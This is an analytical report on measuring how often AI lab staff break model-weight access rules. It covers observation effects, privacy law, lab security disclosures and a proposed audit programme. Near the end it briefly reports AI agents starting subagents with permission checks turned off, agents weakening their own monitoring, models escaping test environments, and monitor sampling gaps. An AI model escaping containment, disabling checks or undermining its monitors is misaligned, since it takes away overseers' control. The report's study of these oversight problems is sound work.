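The sources may give figures too far apart to combine. Suppose the logs suggest that 20% of staff broke a rule, but only 3% admit it in the survey. Many people may be lying or unaware of the rule, or the rule-breakers may have ignored the survey. Some flags in the logs could also be false alarms. The lab can question flagged people before counting them, and add a survey question about what the rule requires. If most people get that question wrong, clearer instructions will help more than a survey method that conceals individual answers.

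In the opposite case, where the logs flag almost no one but 30% of staff admit to a workaround, the lab should compare the kinds of workaround. If people admit to borrowing logins, the logs probably missed it because the activity looks normal. If they admit to reading weights from unapproved machines, which the logs should record, the logging may be faulty or the list of machines out of date. Respondents may also have counted approved exceptions or things they did last year.

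The hardest case to interpret is when the logs and the survey both show little, but people in interviews describe workarounds as routine. Koppel and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that some workarounds may have become accepted as "best practices", and they acknowledge that their data would not capture these. An AI researcher whose whole team uses one login may sincerely answer that she has broken no rule, while the log records an authorised account reading files it is allowed to read. The lab could repeat the survey and ask, "Did you use an account that other people also use?"

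The interviews could also be misleading if several people from one team described the same incident or a system that the lab has since replaced. The interviewer can check when each incident happened and whether other teams do the same. If the practice is current, sitting with a team on a busy evening may show how it gets the weights.

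## How monitoring changes what staff do and report

A researcher who sits with a team on a busy evening may change how the team works that evening. Logs and surveys can have a similar effect if staff know about them and worry about how their employer will use the results. Being watched can distort a count of workarounds in four ways, which do not all push it in the same direction:

| What staff do when watched | Actual breaches | Measured rate |
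|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules while an observer is present | Fall, then return | Too low for ordinary days |
| Move workarounds out of sight | Stay the same | Log rate falls |
| Keep quiet in interviews and surveys | Stay the same | Survey rate falls |
| Give up legitimate work | Stay the same | Event rate rises |

### Better compliance while someone is watching

The clearest evidence comes from hospitals, where electronic devices can record how often staff clean their hands whether or not an auditor is present. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used such a system on two organ transplant wards for eight months. Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways within sight of an auditor as when no auditor was visible. Researchers call this kind of change the Hawthorne effect.

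The difference could partly reflect auditors visiting at busy times, because a count of hand cleaning does not show how often staff should have cleaned their hands. But the rate rose only after the auditors arrived, which suggests that staff were reacting to them. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in a Brazilian intensive care unit, also counted the occasions that called for hand cleaning. Sensors recorded 70.6% compliance while human observers were present and 40.3% when they were not. The 40.3% figure covers all hours of the day and night, so differences in workload may explain some of the gap.

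The effect can disappear as soon as the observer leaves. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) had a student openly observe two rooms of a German intensive care unit on ten mornings, while wireless dispensers recorded every use. Staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have during the sessions, but returned to their usual level immediately afterwards. The researchers estimate that compliance without an observer was about 53%, which is 24% lower. Their averages suggest a larger difference of a third, with staff cleaning their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour during the sessions and 2.6 times on other days. That would put ordinary compliance at about 47%.

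Staff behaviour also depends on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist who had observed the same unit over the years consistently recorded 80% to 85% compliance with hand hygiene. An AI lab would probably see better behaviour during a visit from its head of security than during one from a student. Staff may also warn each other. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, an infection specialist described a nurse going into a room to tell colleagues to wash their hands because observers were outside.

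Evidence from hand cleaning may not apply well to reading model weights, because the tasks are so different. According to the review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of observation depends on frequent opportunities, low initial compliance and how easy it is to comply. A researcher who is being observed can easily fill in a purpose field she usually leaves empty, but she cannot speed up an approval that takes a week. Logs also run all the time, with no visible auditor for staff to react to.

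An announced audit would be more like a ward visit. Suppose the invented lab announces that it will check every read in one week of the quarter. Staff break the rules twice that week and four times in each of the other 12 weeks, for a total of 50 breaches. If the lab multiplies the audited week's count by 13, it will estimate only 26. It can avoid this underestimate by auditing reads from before the announcement, which staff can no longer change.

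### Workarounds that move out of sight

Staff who need a workaround to finish their work may hide it instead of giving it up. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the production floor. Bernstein placed three students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month. Their colleagues taught them quicker ways of doing each task, but told them to use the official method whenever a manager or customer came into view.

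One trick let workers attach barcode stickers at least four times faster, but the suggestion boxes stayed empty. Some lines also used more workers than the rules allowed and sent the extra ones to a rest area during visits. One student noticed that a supervisor wrote "240" on the line's whiteboard every hour without looking at the screen that showed the actual output.

Bernstein then had curtains hung around two of the 16 lines. Counting day and night shifts separately, he compared four curtained teams with 28 others for five months:

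| Working devices produced per hour | Before the curtains | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained teams | 216 | 240 |
| Other teams | 219 | 218 |

The curtains raised output by about 25 devices an hour, or 12%, after allowing for the small drop in the other teams' output. A more cautious calculation, using only one average per team before the change and one after, gives an increase of 21 devices an hour (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 40). The benefit is probably real, but four teams are too few to show how large it was.

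The curtained teams might have worked harder because they felt special. Bernstein argues against this because the night shift's output also rose, even though those workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift. Teams swapped between days and nights about once a month, which weakens this argument. The students' notes are better evidence because they describe workers behind the curtains learning each other's jobs, fixing small faults without waiting for an engineer and no longer posting lookouts.

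Higher output does not show that the shortcuts would be acceptable in a security setting. A factory can test whether a device works, but a copy of model weights on an unapproved machine may cause no visible problem until someone steals it. The curtains hid only how people worked, while the factory's computers still recorded output and defects, so the experiment does not support switching off logs.

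People under observation can control what the observer sees. The teams behind curtains hung their whiteboards on the outside, where the boards still showed steady progress towards the target, and put screens with the real figures inside. Researchers at a lab cannot tell when a security analyst is about to check on them, but once they learn which methods the logs flag, they can choose one that the logs miss.

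Suppose the invented lab announces a new alert for reads from unapproved machines. The same 24 people continue to break the rules, but some of them now operate an approved machine remotely. The share of rule-breakers that the logs catch drops from 50% to 30%, and the number of people flagged falls from 17 to 12. If the lab still assumes a sensitivity of 50%, the Rogan–Gladen correction will put prevalence at 11%, although it is still 20%. The lab would need to repeat its staged breaches after every announcement and include any new methods that staff describe in interviews.

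### Silence in interviews and surveys

Monitoring can also make people less willing to talk, particularly if they have seen a colleague punished. Suppose 12 of the lab's 24 rule-breakers admit a workaround in the first survey. The lab then reprimands several people whom it identified from its logs, and only six admit one in the next survey. The survey estimate of prevalence halves from 10% to 5%, and the estimate from the logs falls from 20% to 11%. Fear of punishment has lowered both figures, but managers may think that two independent sources confirm the success of the reprimands.

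An organisation that relies on its staff to report problems can miss most of them. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people (HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*).

HHS OIG returned to the question in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025). It had already identified 299 patients who suffered harm among 770 who left hospital in October 2018. It asked the hospitals about 266 of the harmful events, and 154 hospitals answered. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the hospitals had not recorded 49% of these events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

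So hospitals are known to have recorded about 35% of the events. That figure includes events they found through other surveillance as well as incident reports, while the 14% covers incident reports alone, so some of the apparent improvement may come from counting more sources.

Fear does not explain all the missing reports. For 46% of the events that hospitals missed, staff had not considered the event harmful, according to OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. A promise of immunity would not have helped with those, because staff saw nothing to report. An AI lab has the same problem when a team regards a shared login as normal. Hospitals also failed to report events they had recorded. Medicare or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, but they reported only five (HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured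 Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*).

### Legitimate work given up

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from legitimate acts or candid speech because they know they are being watched. Acts that never happen leave no record, so researchers have to look for an unexpected drop in activity. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014.

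Visits dropped by more than 30% immediately after the revelations. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had distorted the trend because its readership soared during two conflicts in Gaza. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its visits at the same time, so a chilling effect might explain the remaining ten percentage points or so. Visits to the 47 remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

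The long decline is weaker evidence than the sudden drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's counts of article views covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could have contributed to the decline but can hardly explain the sudden loss of a quarter of visits.

Penney's comparison with less sensitive articles also has mixed results. Visits to 23 articles about domestic security, such as those on the coast guard and border patrol, fell by about 19%, compared with 26% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. He calls the 19% fall statistically insignificant, although his table lists a p-value of 0.01. When he corrected for each month's figure tending to resemble the previous month's, the fall in visits to the security articles disappeared, while the terrorism articles still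 showed a 25% drop. The revelations probably deterred some readers, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

Wikipedia readers can easily avoid a subject, but a researcher with a deadline will probably still load the weights she needs. A lab is more likely to lose optional work, such as running an extra safety test or tracing a puzzling result. These losses could make staff look less compliant. If legitimate reads fell by 10,000, reducing total reads from 50,000 to 40,000, and staff still broke the rules 50 times, the violation rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%.

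Penney could not tell whether readers had lost interest in the subjects or looked them up elsewhere. Similarly, when a lab's logged reads fall, staff may be running fewer tests or running them on copies that the logs do not cover. The lab can compare the number of reads with the number of test results that staff report. If both have fallen, staff are probably running fewer tests. If only the reads have fallen, the lab should look for copies.

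### The case for monitoring

Monitoring deters some people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment at a telemarketing company whose callers earned bonuses for collecting pledges. The company checked some pledges and deducted unconfirmed ones from the bonus totals. During the experiment, it told staff about fewer of the unconfirmed pledges, so that the checks seemed weaker than they were. Cheating increased, although a substantial number of callers did not cheat more. If a lab stopped checking its logs, some researchers might likewise take advantage while others kept following the rules.

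Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in Harvard Business Review's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). Their first study found more misconduct among monitored employees, but this was a correlation, and employers may monitor staff more closely because those staff misbehave. In their second study, an experiment, they gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022). The employees in that half were more likely to cheat.

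Thiel's explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. In an interview with BRINK, he said fair treatment reduces the effect and that the research did not separate different types of monitoring. The participants were also doing tasks for researchers, not working for an employer who could dismiss them. The telemarketing experiment took place in a real job, so it is closer to a lab's situation. However, cheating there earned money, while most security workarounds only save time.

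*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) is the broadest review, but it covers performance rather than rule-breaking. It combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people and found that monitoring increases stress, with no evidence that it improves performance. This undermines the claim that monitoring makes staff more productive. However, a lab keeps access logs to protect its weights, and the review did not test whether logs do that.

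Monitoring also catches people who intend harm and would never admit it in a survey. Log audits uncovered four of the NSA's 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse, one of them within four days. Some rules can only be checked through monitoring, because nobody would remember in an interview which of 50,000 reads came from an unapproved machine. Logs can protect honest staff as well. A manager at a Wyoming truck stop told Cowboy State Daily that monitoring can prove an employee was at work when the time clock has failed to record it. A log could similarly clear a researcher whom the lab suspects of copying a file.

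These are good reasons to log access to weights, but weaker reasons to record every keystroke or film people at their desks. That extra monitoring would reveal little more about the weights and would give staff more reason to hide things.

### Separating measurement from discipline

A lab can keep its logs and still reduce the fear they cause by limiting who uses them and for what. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how supervisors use monitoring. When supervisors used it to control people, performance fell and misconduct rose. The paper contrasts this with using the data for feedback that helped people develop. This supports separating measurement from discipline, but only indirectly, since supervisors in both cases knew whose data they were seeing.

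At the invented lab, a measurement team could receive the logs with a code in place of each account name. Somebody outside the security team would keep the list that matches codes to people. If the measurement team needed to know why someone had made a particular read, the list keeper could pass on the question and return the answer without a name. The security team would continue to investigate suspected theft using its own alerts.

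The two teams cannot be completely separate, because the measurement team has to report anyone it sees sending weights to an outside server. The lab should write down such exceptions in advance and keep them few, because staff will judge the promise by the first exception the lab makes. As with promises to interviewees, the lab should promise only as much protection as it can provide.

Reporting results only for groups also protects staff, but as with survey results, it works less well in a small organisation. Bernstein could remove his factory workers' identities with little risk that anyone would recognise them, because the site employed 65,000 people. Grouping also limits what the lab can learn. Rahe and colleagues recorded hand cleaning by room and stored nothing about individuals, so they could calculate how often staff cleaned their hands but not how many people neglected to. The lab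 needs the codes to measure prevalence, even if it publishes only totals.

Telling staff what the lab records is fair, and often a legal duty, but it will not necessarily make them accept the monitoring. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises an experiment in which people judged companies with heavy monitoring to be less ethical, and hearing the usual justifications did not change their view. Ravid and colleagues found more positive attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. These results suggest that a lab should cut unnecessary monitoring first and then explain what remains. It can tell staff which data it collects, why, who sees them and for how long, without revealing the exact threshold that triggers an alert.

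### Immunity for people who report

US aviation has gone further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but reporters have a reason to trust it because the FAA, which regulates aviation and could punish them, does not handle their reports or receive their names.

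The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. Even if it learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine someone or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. For this second protection to apply, the violation must have been inadvertent, must not reveal a lack of competence, and must be the first that the FAA has found against that person in five years.

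A lab that copied these terms exactly would exclude nearly all workarounds from immunity. A researcher who reads weights on a spare machine because the approved ones are busy does so deliberately, so the second protection would not cover her. To cover such cases, the lab would have to extend immunity to deliberate breaches with no harmful intent. It could still exclude theft, lying to investigators and any case where weights left its systems. It could also require the person to help secure any stray copy, which does more for the lab's safety than a reprimand.

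With wider immunity, staff might treat a report as permission to break the rule again. The lab could protect the first report of each kind of workaround and then offer an approved exception or a better tool. If someone continued after that, the lab could treat the new breach like any other. Laws that protect AI whistleblowers are a separate matter, since they mainly cover people who report their employer's conduct rather than their own.

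Even a trusted reporting system cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Aviation's reports can show only that a problem exists and has occurred at least a certain number of times. If reports at the lab rose from five to 15 in a quarter, staff might be breaking more rules or might trust the scheme more. The lab can check its logs for a similar rise. If there is none, greater trust is the likelier explanation, provided that staff have not found a way around the logs.

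### Legal limits on workplace monitoring

A lab usually cannot avoid these effects by monitoring its staff in secret. The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 require an employer to have a lawful reason for monitoring, to collect no more personal data than it needs and to tell workers what it does. The employer must also assess the effect on workers before any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to them. The data protection regulator's guidance on monitoring workers (2023) accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. Separate regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept communications on their own systems for purposes such as detecting unauthorised use, if they have made all reasonable efforts to inform users.

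The EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes similar duties. Consent is seldom a sound legal basis for monitoring under the regulation, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Member states can add their own rules. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which could include software that scores staff by how suspicious their access looks. The high-risk rules, which require employers to tell workers before using such a system, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

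US federal law is more permissive. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally prohibits intercepting communications, with exceptions for consent and some ordinary business uses, and no general federal law requires private employers to announce that they monitor computers. But New York employers must give new staff written notice if they monitor email, telephone or internet use, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies a right to know what personal information their employer collects and why. Federal labour law also restricts surveillance of staff who organise or discuss their working conditions. A lab that searched messages for complaints about its access rules could therefore break the law, even if it only wanted to find workarounds.

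## Checking whether weight-access rules are followed in AI labs

Privacy law limits how closely an AI lab may watch its staff, but a lab can still log who reads its model weights and check whether they followed the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described how they protect their weights. No lab is known to have published the share of staff who work around the rules or the share of reads that involve a workaround.

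### What the labs disclose

Anthropic has published the most about individual controls. In October 2024, it set out plans to tighten access to weights. Nobody would keep permanent, high-level access. People who needed the weights would get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after confirming their identity with a hardware device, writing a justification and getting an employee's approval. The company also planned to search its logs automatically for access to weights and to use fake weight files to catch intruders.

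Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, according to a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). They include two-person approval, limits on how much data can leave the network, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has a gap that many researchers use.

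Anthropic has a separate process for checking whether it follows its own safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the executive in charge of the policy. The board receives an update on these reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. This review covers procedures rather than results, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without examining any reads of the weights.

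Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development work. Anthropic plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The records could also be used to estimate how often workarounds occur, although the roadmap does not mention doing this.

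OpenAI said in a June 2024 post that its research systems required more than one person to approve access to stored weights, restricted outgoing network traffic, and monitored for misuse in several ways. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for regular independent security audits, with public summaries of their findings and key metrics. A workaround rate would be a suitable metric for those summaries.

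Google DeepMind has said less about individual access. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, described a security level at which, with rare exceptions, nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights on their own. The September 2025 version matches dangerous capabilities to security levels from RAND's report on model weights. These levels indicate how strong the protection should be, but not how many people have access or how Google checks what they do with it.

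### What laws and guidance require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The framework must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an outside audit.

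SB 53 requires these companies to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report, and at least every quarter it must inform its officers and directors. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so none of the invented lab's 50 rule-breaking reads would qualify. They could still matter legally, because a company may be breaking its duty to follow its framework if the framework promises that two people approve all access and staff routinely approve their own requests.

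The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. For the most capable models, its security measures include:

- a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
- monitoring of access, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
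- a list of authorised people and software, which the company reviews at least every six months
- regular independent security reviews, where appropriate.

Signatories can use different measures if they achieve the same objectives. They must report a serious security breach involving weights to the EU's AI Office within five days, and inform their workers about the whistleblower policy every year. The code does not require a workaround rate, but a lab that kept the register and the list would already have most of the data needed for the rate's denominator.

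RAND's 2024 report recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, setting up a programme against insider threats, and having outside teams test the defences by attacking them. It defined five security levels. The third covers criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth covers ordinary operations by the most capable state attackers. A shorter RAND playbook repeated the main advice, and later RAND work also looked at protecting research ideas. Anthropic now recommends roughly the fourth level for the whole industry once models can do certain dangerous things, but does not commit to reaching it alone. RAND's levels describe which defences a lab should have, so a lab could install all of them without knowing how often its staff get around them.

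### The 2026 reports about OpenAI

Three news stories in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about security at OpenAI. The one that went back furthest was a Reuters report from November, also carried by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work.

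OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain the model weights. This answers the suggestion that anyone with access to the code could also copy the models, but OpenAI did not say how many people can read the weights or whether they follow the rules when they do.

The staff's warnings reached the board, but some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI said that it invests heavily in security, and one source said that in August an executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security.

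In September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (carried in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. Months after the emails, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

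According to the headline of 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, OpenAI ignored the employees, although the executives did reply. The summary also reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. If OpenAI judged those channels by the share of messages answered, these emails would count as a success. A better measure would be whether someone with the authority to delay a test looked into the warning and recorded a decision.

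On 13 October, the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that a court filing also says he used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026), researchers call for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

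If the allegation is true, the engineer was spying, which is not a workaround. The case also provides little evidence about reporting channels, because a spy has no reason to report himself and his colleagues may not have noticed anything.

None of these stories measures compliance with weight-access rules. They don't report how many people had access, how many reads there were, or how many breaches occurred. A lab could have had the same three problems whether its staff followed all the rules or broke them every day.

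### What is different about a lab

Very few people may have access to the weights. Suppose the invented lab took the advice of the RAND experts who wanted numbers in the low tens, and cut access from 120 people to 20. One rule-breaker would then change prevalence by five percentage points, and an anonymous survey would give respondents little protection. The lab would do better to interview all 20 and check every read that other records do not explain. If the 20 read weights as often as before, the lab would have about 500 such reads to check each quarter, which would take 125 hours.

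The 100 people who lost access might then ask the 20 who kept it to load weights for them. The lab should therefore keep surveying people who have lost access, since they may need a workaround.

People outside a lab may also have access to its weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. A lab that counts only its own employees among those with access would miss a technician at one of those companies.

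Contractors, who may not appear on the staff list, can also misuse access. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, but the case is a good reason to open the lab's reporting channel to contractors and other outsiders.

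#### Staff who run the logs

Some of the people being checked may run the systems that record their activity. An engineer who can change the storage software can probably also change what it logs, and may do so for an innocent reason, such as to stop the log from filling a disk. The lab can copy each log entry to a system that those engineers cannot edit, then compare the storage log with an independent record of network transfers. If the log shows 50,000 reads but the network carried 50,300 transfers of weight files, the lab needs to explain the 300 extra transfers.

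A log can fail without anyone tampering with it. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its models for contractors without the filters that block dangerous biological information. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Anyone relying on the flags would have seen none and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. A lab can guard against this by staging one harmless breach a week and checking that it appears in the log.

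Anthropic's security standard for its weights does not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, and the company says that no leading developer can yet stop them or the most capable state attackers. Most workarounds are much less elaborate than such theft, so the lab can still measure them, but its count may miss people who are skilled at hiding.

#### Research that changes quickly

Research plans often change faster than permissions. A researcher may get approval in January to load a model for a safety test, then use it for a training experiment in March. If her approval lasts 90 days, the log will show a valid approval with an outdated purpose. The lab could count these cases separately from those where the stated purpose was false from the start, because a shorter approval period or a quick way to update the form may fix outdated purposes. New computing clusters also need checking as they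 open, since an old logging rule may not cover them.

#### AI agents using staff accounts

Suppose an AI agent working through a researcher's account keeps retrying a failed job overnight and makes 500 forbidden reads of model weights. The invented lab's event rate would jump from 0.1% to about 1.1%, while prevalence would rise by less than one percentage point, if at all. The lab couldn't tell from either figure that software had caused the increase, so it needs to give each agent its own identity and log who started it, for what task and with which permissions.

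The lab also has to decide whom to count when an agent uses an unapproved machine to read weights. If the researcher told the agent to use that machine, the workaround is hers. If she gave it a permitted task and it chose the machine itself, she did not deliberately break a rule. The lab should still count the reads as breaches, but in a separate category for agents. A survey is a poor way to find these cases because the researcher may not know what the agent did.

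An incident at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to determine afterwards whether an agent's action was intentional. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic learned about the agents from the damage, because it was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

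Agents have also weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. Even when monitoring works, it may cover very little. The August report gave a sampling rate of 0.2% for some of Anthropic's internal agent traffic. At that rate, a monitor would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of 50 separate breaches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models and had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

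More records will help only if somebody examines them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months, until the company began reviewing its test transcripts. AI can speed up such reviews, but it makes mistakes. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI described the AI tools investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable". A lab should test an AI reviewer with staged breaches, as it would any other detector.

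### A one-year programme

The invented lab could measure its workarounds over one calendar year. The person in charge should be someone neither the head of security nor the head of research can overrule, such as a head of internal audit who reports to the board. The table gives a possible order for the work.

| When | Work | Who runs it | What staff are promised | What leadership sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
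| January | Define breaches and list everyone with access | Internal audit, with the owners of the rules | Written terms before any questions | The definitions and the list |
| February–March | Interview about 40 people and observe two teams | Outside researchers | The lab will not receive names or notes | Types of workaround and waiting times |
| April–June | Repair the logs and stage harmless breaches | A measurement team, with volunteers | Codes will replace account names | Gaps found and repaired |
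| July–September | Log a full quarter and audit a sample of reads | The measurement team | No punishment for harmless breaches found this way | Urgent dangers only |
| October | Survey everyone anonymously about that quarter | Outside researchers | No background questions or team results | The response rate and overall answers |
| November | Combine the results and have them reviewed | The measurement team and an outside reviewer | The reviewer will check that the lab kept its promises | The estimated range and the reviewer's objections |
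| December | Change the rules and decide what to publish | The chief executive and the board | Staff will hear the results first | The full report, without names |

The lab might think that 120 people can read its weights, then find 131 accounts with permission on the January list. Of the other 11, eight might belong to automated jobs and three to people who have left. The lab should remove those three accounts at once and check whether anyone has used them.

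The interviews come first so that their findings can guide the log searches and the staged breaches. Repairs to the logs should finish by the end of June, because a change to the logs in August could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

In early October, before the survey, the person who keeps the list of codes sends letters to people whose breaches the lab has confirmed, so the measurement team never needs their names. The letters should repeat that harmless breaches will go unpunished. The survey can then include a question about the letters for use in the capture–recapture estimate.

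Staff should know before the first interview that this promise does not cover the security team's investigations of suspected theft. A manager who punishes someone for an honest survey answer could ruin the next year's results, so the board should treat such punishment as a serious breach too.

The programme would take about 500 hours of staff time, or a little over a quarter of one person's working year. That estimate allows an hour for each of 40 interviews, 10 minutes for each of 120 surveys, half an hour for each of 100 staged breaches and 15 minutes for each of 1,540 audited reads. It leaves out the outside researchers' time, second opinions on the audited reads and the repairs to the logs, which may well take more time than everything else.

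By December, leadership will have an estimated range for how common workarounds are. To decide what to change, they also need to know which rules people broke, how long staff had waited for access and how much work is lost to each control. Anthropic has built prototypes of secure research environments to test how much they would reduce productivity. Before introducing new controls, a lab could use similar tests to identify the ones people are likely to bypass.

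### What an outside reviewer checks

The reviewer needs more than the finished report, since a lab could calculate everything correctly from a list that leaves out half the accounts. They should check the lab's list of people against the permissions the storage system grants, and confirm that the lab wrote its definitions before it saw any results. They should also judge a random sample of reads without knowing the lab's verdicts, and stage a few breaches without telling the security team. The reviewer can check disciplinary records to see whether managers kept the promise to staff.

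Anthropic's experience shows that outsiders can review confidential material. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced their conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

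OpenAI announced on 2 November that outside researchers would join a new security effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). But people who help improve a lab's security are not ideal judges of how well it works, because they would be assessing their own work. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company and advise against any whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The same rules would suit a review of security workarounds.

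### What a lab could publish

A lab could safely publish the broad definitions it used, the survey's response rate and the reviewer's opinion. It could also report how long staff usually wait for access and whether that has improved. It should leave out the names of machines, the workarounds its logs miss and any weakness it has not yet fixed.

Some figures that look harmless alone reveal more when combined. If the invented lab announced that it had identified 12 rule-breakers out of an estimated 24, anyone could work out that its checks miss about half. Exact percentages can also help outsiders guess how many people have access. A rounded figure such as "about a fifth of staff with access" is safer, as long as the lab does not publish the number of rule-breakers elsewhere.

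There is a good case for not publishing the share of staff who break the access rules. A spy choosing between two labs would prefer the one where a third of staff break them, because an unusual read of the weights would attract less attention there and employees might be easier to talk into bending a rule. A published rate could also reach AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left certain monitoring weaknesses out of its public report to keep them out of search engines and training data.

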